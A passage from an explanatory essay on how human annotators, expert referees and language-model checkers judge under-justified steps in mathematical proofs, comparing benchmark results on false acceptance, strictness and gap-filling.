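The annotators for *AutoPRM*, who used the same definition, also had the standard solution. If the model skips an argument that appears there, the annotator can look it up. This should make the labels more accurate, but a correct verdict no longer shows that the annotator could fill the gap. If the model takes a different route, the standard solution may not help much, or may lead the annotator to reject a sound argument because it looks unfamiliar.

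#### ProcessBench and the missing disputes

*ProcessBench* (2024) is a test set for models that look for the first error in a solution. Three people annotated each solution, and a fourth and a fifth joined if necessary, until three agreed. The table shows how often the first three annotators all agreed, and how many of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step.

| Source of problems | First three agreed, solution has an error | First three agreed, solution has no error | Correct answers with a faulty step |
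|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Annotators agree less as the problems get harder, and they agree least on faulty solutions. We would expect this if fewer annotators can follow the harder steps. But some annotators may have agreed that a solution was wrong and disagreed only about where it first went wrong. They can agree more easily on a solution without errors because there is only one right answer to give.

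The last column shows that, at olympiad level, more than half of the solutions with correct final answers had a fault somewhere in the reasoning. An annotator who checks less carefully after seeing a correct answer would therefore risk missing faults.

The shares of solutions that needed three, four and five annotators add up to 100%, so every solution in these figures reached agreement. The figures exclude any solution on which no three of five annotators gave the same answer. Leaving such solutions out is reasonable for a test set, which needs reliable answers, but it can remove the steps that would test the labeler hypothesis.

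Suppose a model skips a false argument at step 4 and the error becomes visible at step 7. If 40% of annotators would mark step 4, 40% would mark step 7 and 20% would find no error, the chance that no three of five annotators agree is about 31%. For an arithmetic slip that 90% of annotators would mark at the same step, with the rest evenly divided between two other answers, the chance is about 0.6%. Dropping the unresolved cases would therefore remove the solution with the gap about fifty times as often as the one with the slip.

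Agreement among annotators also does not correct a mistake that most of them make. If 70% of annotators would approve a false step because they cannot see that it is false, at least three out of five will approve it about 84% of the time. The test set would then list the solution as correct without recording any objections.

According to *LeanPRM* (2026), *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if the omission affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* marks the first unjustified step, so the two can label the same true claim differently. *LeanPRM* presents this as a probable but untested explanation for most of its checker's shortfall on *ProcessBench*.

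### What has replaced paid step labels

PRM800K dates from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since found cheaper ways to label steps for training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a move from human labels to automatic ones and, more recently, to labels from formal verification tools.

Some instructions written for human labelers are now used to prompt models. As xlinker1 points out, guidelines for labelers are in effect a prompt for people, and the most direct way to get more labels is to give a model a prompt based on them. The rule in *VersaPRM* is close to OpenAI's wording, and it too marks a step bad if it takes too much effort to verify. But it replaces OpenAI's "30 seconds and a sheet of paper" with "extensive effort", and it is less clear what that means for a model.

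People now often check a sample of a model's labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns answering questions with the help of a search engine, reports that the researchers annotated 50 solutions themselves and agreed with the model's step labels 84% of the time. They also compared the labels with those of a stronger model, using kappa, the measure of agreement used in the study of conference referees. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which the paper attributes to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds something useful. These are not mathematical proofs, and reasoning made up only a tenth of the steps in the audit. Still, overall agreement can be high even when agreement on the reasoning steps is little better than chance.

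*LeanPRM* translates each step into Lean and labels it correct if Lean accepts the translation, so the label doesn't depend on whether a person finds the step convincing. But Lean can reject a sound step because the translation went wrong. An audit of one class of rejected steps found that 26 of 30 were sound, and the team excludes such classes from its training data. This avoids false labels, but steps that are hard to translate may also be the ones that leave out the most.

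Many test sets still use human judgement as the standard, and the judges are now usually experts. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses 550 problems with model-written proofs, in which experts marked the first faulty step. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs in their own fields. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. On the grading scale, a fundamental failure of logic scores 0.25 and an oversight in the exposition scores 0.9. A grader who finds a gap has to decide which of these it is closer to, which depends on whether the missing argument exists and how hard it is to find.

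### Experts grading whole proofs

Tests that check only final answers cannot show whether a model's argument is complete. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) therefore evaluated 11 models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest that requires full proofs, and found that their ability to write rigorous proofs was substantially limited. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) then provided human verdicts on more than 5,000 model-written proofs, many of them for olympiad problems.

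The team that built the corpus also trained a small model on it, and the model judged proofs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger general model at the time. That result is useful if the human verdicts are right. But if the graders missed a certain kind of gap, a model trained on their verdicts would probably miss it too, and its agreement with them would count as success.

#### The first round of First Proof

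Research problems are harder to grade because there is no published solution to compare with. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their unpublished work in *First Proof* and posted the answers in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions with an AI system before the group revealed the answers.

OpenAI reported in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that it first believed its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Based on expert feedback, it still gave five other attempts a high chance of being correct. Scientific American reported that experts began to question some plausible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers were out.

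So people formed favourable first opinions of proofs that later failed. This is only weak support for the labeler hypothesis, because a proof can fail at a step that is written out in full. The organisers did not grade this round, and the first opinion on the problem 2 attempt came from the company whose model produced it.

*RMA* (2026) describes a more careful assessment of solutions to the same ten problems. At least three experts judged each solution, and it counted as correct or incorrect only if all of them agreed. The team reported every split verdict as inconclusive, rather than dropping it or settling it by majority vote, so readers can see how often the experts disagreed.

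#### What referees did at the gaps in the second round

The organisers ran the next round much more like a journal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tested four AI systems on ten new problems. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Seventeen solutions passed, either as essentially flawless or with minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

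The referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. One solution to a problem about matroids, which generalise linear independence, covered easy material at length. Its argument for the crucial step was one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited works irrelevant to the claim. All of its referees rejected the solution.

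Another solution to the same problem gives the clearest evidence of what experts do when they cannot fill a gap. It relied on a claim that it presented as known from the literature. One of its citations proved only a special case, another was irrelevant, and the claim turned out not to be in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true. They spent a lot of time on it and came up with some ideas for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the final decision was to reject it.

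These referees believed the claim and had found nothing wrong with it, yet they did not approve the step. The hypothesis predicts that labelers would approve it. The referees could also judge the step under-justified without being able to fill the gap, because they knew the literature well enough to see that the missing argument was neither published nor routine.

A problem in probability is an even clearer example. Two systems relied on similar lemmas comparing weighted sums with simple averages, and cited papers that do not contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one lemma and pointed out that a slightly weaker version of the other would yield a form of an open conjecture. No reviewer could have been expected to fill that last gap, but a specialist could recognise how large it was.

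Someone without that knowledge might have approved both lemmas. The referees of a solution in another field, stochastic differential equations, noticed that the model had misquoted a theorem. The theorem guarantees a property almost everywhere, meaning that any exceptions have total weight zero, but the model claimed it everywhere. That difference was the central difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. Their remark supports the hypothesis for less skilled readers, but it is only expert opinion, since no non-experts took part.

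When a referee was unsure whether an error or gap called for minor or major revisions, the editors suggested calling it minor if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix it that the correction would not need review. Referees could therefore pass a gap without filling it themselves, by predicting that someone else could. Some of those predictions may be wrong, and since the organisers did not plant any errors, nobody knows how many of the 17 passing solutions still contain a false or unsupported step.

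Scientific American reported that the final scores were also somewhat uncertain because some answers fell on the edge of the standard for minor revisions. A third round followed on 14 October 2026, with five systems and ten more problems, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

### Why experts may catch gaps that labelers miss

The First Proof referees had more mathematical skill than OpenAI's PRM800K labelers, and also far more time. If each of the 39 solutions received two or three reports, split evenly among 30 referees, each referee read about three or four solutions during the two-day meeting and had roughly half a day for each. A labeler was supposed to verify a step in about 30 seconds. If referees caught more gaps than labelers, a researcher could not attribute the difference to skill without giving both groups the same amount of time.

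Some of the referees also knew the human solution, since their reports compare the submissions with it. A referee who has seen where the hard step comes in one proof knows what to look for in another that follows the same plan. Without that knowledge, a referee must first work out which step of a model's solution is hard, which can be difficult when the solution spends pages on routine details.

#### Pay

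The way labelers are paid could make them more or less likely to pass a gap. In the second phase of PRM800K, labeling of a solution ended at the first step marked negative. A labeler paid a fixed fee per solution could therefore save time by rejecting a step early, unless explaining the error took longer than reading the rest. A labeler paid per step would earn more by approving steps and reading on. An hourly wage removes both incentives, but labelers may still feel pressure to finish a reasonable number of solutions.

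The First Proof referees each received modest research funding, and other experts in their field could read their reports, so they risked their reputations if they approved a bad proof. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, still called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in her interview with Scientific American. If more of this work falls to people with less time and no reputation at stake, they may be less thorough.

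#### Fluent prose

A reader who cannot follow an argument may judge it by how well it is written, which was a reasonable clue with human authors. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that a terrible mathematician would also write mathematics terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". He warns that the models' answers "will always look convincing", so mathematicians might accept incorrect arguments because they look rigorous.

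The second round of First Proof supports his point that style is now a poor guide to correctness. Referees found the rejected matroid solution, the one with the vague paragraph, generally lucid and readable. They passed a lattice theory solution as essentially flawless, even though one of them found its technical arguments unmotivated and hard to check line by line. They judged a topology solution mathematically correct, but far too long and stylistically below publication standard.

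In these cases the referees judged the mathematics separately from the prose. A labeler with 30 seconds and no knowledge of the field is much less able to do this, and might approve a step because of a confident, well-written "clearly". An experiment could test this by giving labelers the same gap in fluent and in clumsy prose. If those who cannot fill the gap approve the fluent version more often, they are relying on the writing.

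## Whether language models accept under-justified steps

Language models now do much of the checking that developers used to pay people to do. A model could make the same error as a labeler who cannot fill a gap in a proof and approves whatever does not look wrong. This error is easier to test for in models than in people, because researchers can run dozens of models on the same steps.

### How to score a checker

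A checker can reject a sound step or approve a faulty one, and researchers measure these mistakes separately. The true positive rate is the share of sound steps that the checker approves. The true negative rate is the share of faulty steps that it rejects. Faulty steps that it approves are called false acceptances.

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of sound steps a checker approves and the share of faulty steps it rejects. It stays closer to the lower rate than the plain average does. For example, a checker that approves 90 of 100 sound steps and rejects 30 of 100 faulty ones has a plain average of 60%, which makes it look better than it is, since it accepts 70 faulty steps. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 90 × 30 / (90 + 30) = 45%. A checker that approves everything has a plain average of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0.

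### Weak models approve nearly every step

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. They kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, and 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree, spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, or about ten minutes per step, whereas OpenAI had expected its labelers to verify a step in about 30 seconds. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. They had the official solutions and could use software, including language models, so a step marked correct does not show that an annotator could have filled a gap in it without help.

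A step failed if it made an unfounded leap, left out a case, or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. If a solution used "by a similar argument" to justify a second case, annotators had to confirm that the case did follow. This suggests that a step could pass without its argument if the annotator could rebuild it.

The researchers then asked 29 models for a verdict on every step. The table shows seven of them.

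| Model | Sound steps approved | Faulty steps rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97.0% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4% |

The models approve sound steps at similar rates but vary greatly in how many faulty steps they reject. Llama-3.3-70B approved about 95% of all the steps it was given, including nine out of ten faulty ones.

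Pandit and colleagues examined several of Seed-OSS-36B's mistakes and found that it repeatedly accepted partial or under-justified claims. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the coefficients of two polynomials after showing only that they were equal at a single value. Polynomials with different coefficients can be equal at one value, as x + 1 and 2x are at x = 1. The human annotator rejected the step for this reason, but Seed-OSS-36B approved it without mentioning the gap. Trying to write out the missing argument would probably have exposed the problem.

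Some false acceptances may come from the instructions. The models' prompt omitted the annotators' rule about unfounded leaps and defined a correct step as one whose content is correct and consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. A true claim without support, such as "Clearly n² + n is even", meets that definition, so a model could follow its prompt and still approve a step that the annotators had rejected. But GPT-5 rejected 79% of the faulty steps with the same prompt, so the wording cannot account for most of the difference between models.

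Some steps also count as faulty only because they rely on an earlier error. If one step claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8, both count as incorrect, even though the second addition is right. A checker that misses one early gap can therefore be marked wrong on every step that builds on it.

Models sometimes rejected a faulty solution without finding the error. GPT-5 marked at least one step incorrect in 94% of the solutions that contained an error. When asked separately for the first incorrect step, it named the right one in only 63% of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91% and 53%. Alcock and Weber found something similar among students: most of those who rejected a flawed proof had no legitimate mathematical reason for doing so.

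### Newer models and a stricter prompt

Developers have since replaced most of these models. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer ones on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The models had to judge each proof as a whole. This time the prompt instructed them to treat a claim as correct only if the proof justified it adequately. If a step was plausible but under-justified, they were to point out the gap and judge conservatively.

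| Model | Valid proofs approved | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4% |

Even with an explicit rule against unsupported claims, Claude Opus 4.8 approved more than 60% of the invalid proofs. The test came too early to include GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof that September.

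The only model in both studies, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 80% of the faulty solutions in *Hard2Verify* but only 39% of the invalid proofs here, so these scores do not mean that models have become worse at checking. Kong and colleagues deliberately picked hard cases by running a smaller model several times on each proof, dropping the proofs that were trivial to judge, and keeping plausible ones on which its verdicts varied.

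The expert labels may also be biased toward the models' judgments, because annotators saw model-written assessments, including a guess at the first error, next to each proof. They were told not to trust these assessments by default, but an annotator who could not fill a gap in a proof might still have relied on them. If the models tended to make the same mistakes, the labels could contain those mistakes too, and the models would then look more accurate than they are.

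GPT-5.5 approved 112 invalid proofs, 74 of which Kong and colleagues classified as having reasoning errors. This category includes unjustified leaps, which they define as nontrivial claims made without adequate proof, often with a word such as "clearly". It also includes circular arguments, false statements and miscalculations, so fewer than 74 of the proofs may have contained a leap. Another 25 had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments.

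The models' explanations were often worse than their verdicts. A second model compared each explanation with the experts' analysis and gave partial credit for a rejection that missed the main error. Under this scoring, GPT-5.5's score for rejecting invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

### Whether a good checker has to be a good solver

In *Hard2Verify*, the models that rejected the most faulty steps also tended to be the best at solving hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some minimum solving ability. But when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always larger than the share they had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving.

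Both findings can hold because one compares different models and the other compares each model with itself. Suppose a weak model writes 50% of its steps correctly and judges 70% of steps correctly, while a strong model writes 70% correctly and judges 85% correctly. The strong model is better at both tasks, and both models judge steps more accurately than they write them.

The comparison of each model with itself is also easy to pass. A checker that approves every step agrees with the annotators only on the correct steps, so its checking score equals the share of steps written correctly. A checker scores higher than that if it rejects more faulty steps than sound ones. Llama-3.3-70B would pass on the full set of solutions, although other models wrote them, even though it approved nine out of ten faulty steps. About 58% of the steps were correct, and it gave the right verdict on 61%.

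Neither finding separates gaps from plain errors. The label "incorrect" covers a wrong sum, an unsupported step and a step that inherits an earlier mistake. Strong solvers could therefore do better because they notice more false statements, even if they are no better at noticing missing reasons. Testing this would require annotators to mark which incorrect steps were only under-justified and researchers to score those separately.

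Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 newer models proved and checked, using 31 doctoral-level problems that the models had tried to prove and for which they had also judged other proofs. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Proving had a correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs, −0.49 with approving valid ones, and only 0.21 with overall balanced F1.

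The better provers were thus stricter judges, but not much better ones overall. They may have noticed more real errors, or they may have applied a higher standard to every proof, which would also raise one rate and lower the other. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, with the third-best proving score but a place among the more lenient checkers.

According to Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 overlooks many reasoning errors of kinds it rarely makes in its own proofs. The proofs it judged were by other models and may contain far more of these errors, which could partly explain the difference. It is also unclear whether models are more likely to overlook gaps in their own work. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest rate of catching errors on its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had its lowest rate on Gemini's.

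### More thinking or more votes

Giving a model more time to reason made it a better checker. When Pandit and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to high, balanced F1 on single steps rose from 61% to 75% for gpt-oss-120b and from 60% to 71% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Running gpt-oss-20b up to 16 times at low effort and taking the majority verdict did not meaningfully improve its performance.

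The researchers' explanation is that a checker has to work through the steps in order, so many rushed verdicts cannot replace one careful reading. Simple arithmetic could also explain the result, because voting favors the most common verdict, which is approval when a gap is subtle. If each quick check has a 30% chance of finding a gap, a majority of nine independent checks will find it only about 10% of the time.

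Requiring all nine checks to approve a proof reverses this, raising the chance of catching the same gap to 96%. But if each check also has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the nine together will reject 17% of sound proofs.

Kong and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to a checker trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. Requiring eight unanimous approvals raised its rejection of invalid proofs from 77% to 85% and lowered its approval of valid ones only from 81% to 79%. The comparison used just 94 proofs, so the true drop in approvals of valid proofs could be larger. The small drop suggests that the eight checks' errors were not independent and that they tended to wrongly reject the same valid proofs.

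### Making the checker write out the missing argument

A model that only has to give a verdict can accept a step with a gap without trying to fill it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) presents an agent built on GPT-5.4 that must write out each step in more detail before accepting it. The agent lists what the step uses from the rest of the proof, which outside results it needs, and what is routine background.

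In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, for example, one step goes from "a² is even" to "a is even", where a is a whole number. The agent would record "a² is even" as a fact from the proof. It would record the lemma, that any whole number with an even square is even, as an outside result, and would have to prove it or cite a precise source.

The agent must also follow the proof's own argument and may not silently substitute a better one, as GPT-6 Astra did when it translated a faulty factorisation into Lean. If the agent cannot complete a step, the step stays open. It can mark a step as flawed only by naming a false statement or an invalid inference, and it must then re-examine that objection. The proof passes when every step has passed, and fails if the agent confirms a flaw or goes through five further rounds without progress. A proof can therefore fail because of a step that the agent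 can neither justify nor refute.

Sun tried this in June 2026 on 21 model-written proofs from the first round of First Proof. Eleven were valid. The ten invalid proofs included the attempt at problem 2 that OpenAI had first thought likely correct. A method got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs approved (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
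|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Agent that writes out each step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Models that judged the whole proof caught about eight of the ten invalid proofs, and the agent caught all ten. Sentence-by-sentence checking without the written elaboration caught nine. Adding the elaboration caught one more invalid proof but misjudged one more valid one, so the two methods judged the same number of proofs correctly. With so few proofs, a difference of one could easily be chance.

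The three simpler methods all kept approving a proof of problem 7 by Aletheia, a mathematical research agent. The proof relies on the Euler characteristic, which for a surface made of flat pieces is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. If one finite shape covers another twice, every piece appears twice, so the Euler characteristic doubles. The proof applies this rule to infinite shapes, where it does not always hold. A reader who knows the finite rule could easily accept this step. Sun's agent has to state the rule as an outside result and find support for it.

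Even this requirement does not guarantee that the agent will catch the error. In a separate test, Sun ran it ten times on a shortened version of the same proof. It rejected the proof nine times, but in the other run it accepted the faulty step at the start without examining it carefully. Some of its reasons for rejection were also poor. It objected that the step contradicted earlier statements, which is what a proof by contradiction is meant to show.

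Sun got better results than all of these with a much simpler method, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". It judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussions of First Proof, and had discarded the agent's runs whenever their logs contained references to such material. The suspicion is reasonable, but a well-chosen question may still work as well as the elaborate procedure, and ruling that out would require repeating the test on unpublished proofs.

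### How many gaps models can fill

The number of sound steps a strict checker rejects depends on which gaps it can fill. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test that measures the ability to fill gaps separately. It turns textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 small tasks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and translates them into Lean.

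One example is about an even function, for which f(x) = f(−x). The written solution differentiates both sides and concludes that f′(x) = −f′(−x). The model receives the original equation, the assumption that f is differentiable, and the conclusion. It then has to write a Lean proof of the conclusion from the first two.

Lean's standard automatic procedures together filled 11% of the gaps, so by that test only about one step in nine of an ordinary textbook solution is obvious. Small models that specialise in formal proofs filled between 32% and 35%, given eight attempts at each gap. On a smaller sample of 280 gaps and the 280 exercises they came from, the researchers also tested general models:

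| Model | Gaps filled within eight attempts | Whole exercises proved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 81% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (specialised) | 39% | 7% |

Filling a gap was much easier than proving the whole exercise, partly because the model could use everything the solution had already established. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 filled the same number of gaps, although one proved 50% more exercises than the other. A checker may therefore be able to rebuild each step of a proof that it could not have found itself.

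*ProofGap* does not show whether the models would detect a bad step, because every gap in it has a Lean proof and so can be filled. A model that accepted every step would make no errors on these gaps. The scores may also understate what models can do in ordinary prose, since a model can follow an argument and still fail to express it in Lean.

Claude Opus 4.8, which was tested in both this study and *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, filled 88% of the textbook gaps but rejected only 38% of the invalid proofs. The two figures are not directly comparable because the proofs were harder and the gaps were already formalised. Still, a lenient checker may be able to rebuild many steps but not attempt to when it only has to give a verdict. Asking the same model both to judge a step and to fill it could test this.

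### What strictness costs

A checker that approved a step only after proving it in Lean, and could prove 88% of sound steps, would reject the other 12%. The median exercise in *ProofGap* has seven gaps. If failures were independent, the checker would pass only about 41% of sound solutions with seven gaps. It would pass more if the failures were concentrated in a few hard solutions.

GPT-5.5 shows the same drawback without Lean. It rejected 95 valid proofs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as errors. Despite this strictness, it approved 112 invalid proofs in the same test. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much more lenient model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but approved 251 invalid ones.

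Sun's agent rejected three valid proofs because it did not account for the conventions of their fields. One concerned certain symmetry groups that specialists assume to be linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition does not require this, and the agent did not accept the added assumption. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists usually assume they are positive.

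In these cases the agent had found places where the text left out something the argument needed. An expert fills such gaps without noticing them. When Sun gave the agent the missing assumption about the groups and a sketch of the official solution, it verified the proof. A strict checker that reasons well may therefore still reject a step because the checker lacks background knowledge that the author took for granted.

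Partial credit can make such verdicts less severe. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) to grade proofs on a three-point scale. A complete proof with every step justified gets 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. A proof with an omission that experts would forgive then loses half the mark instead of all of it. As with the *QEDBENCH* scale, the grader still has to decide how serious the gap is.

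Kong and colleagues similarly distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as small omitted justifications. But they count a proof as fully correct only if the experts recorded neither kind. Some of the approvals they count as false may therefore involve omissions that an expert could fix in one line.

A model's strictness also depends on its training. When Kong and colleagues trained their checker on more expert-labelled difficult proofs, most of which were faulty, it rejected 80% of invalid proofs but approved only 57% of valid ones. They then had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data as examples of correct work. Approval of valid proofs rose to 81%, while rejection of invalid ones fell slightly, to 77%. The repaired proofs may have taught the checker to recognise properly filled gaps, but other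 valid proofs might have worked just as well.
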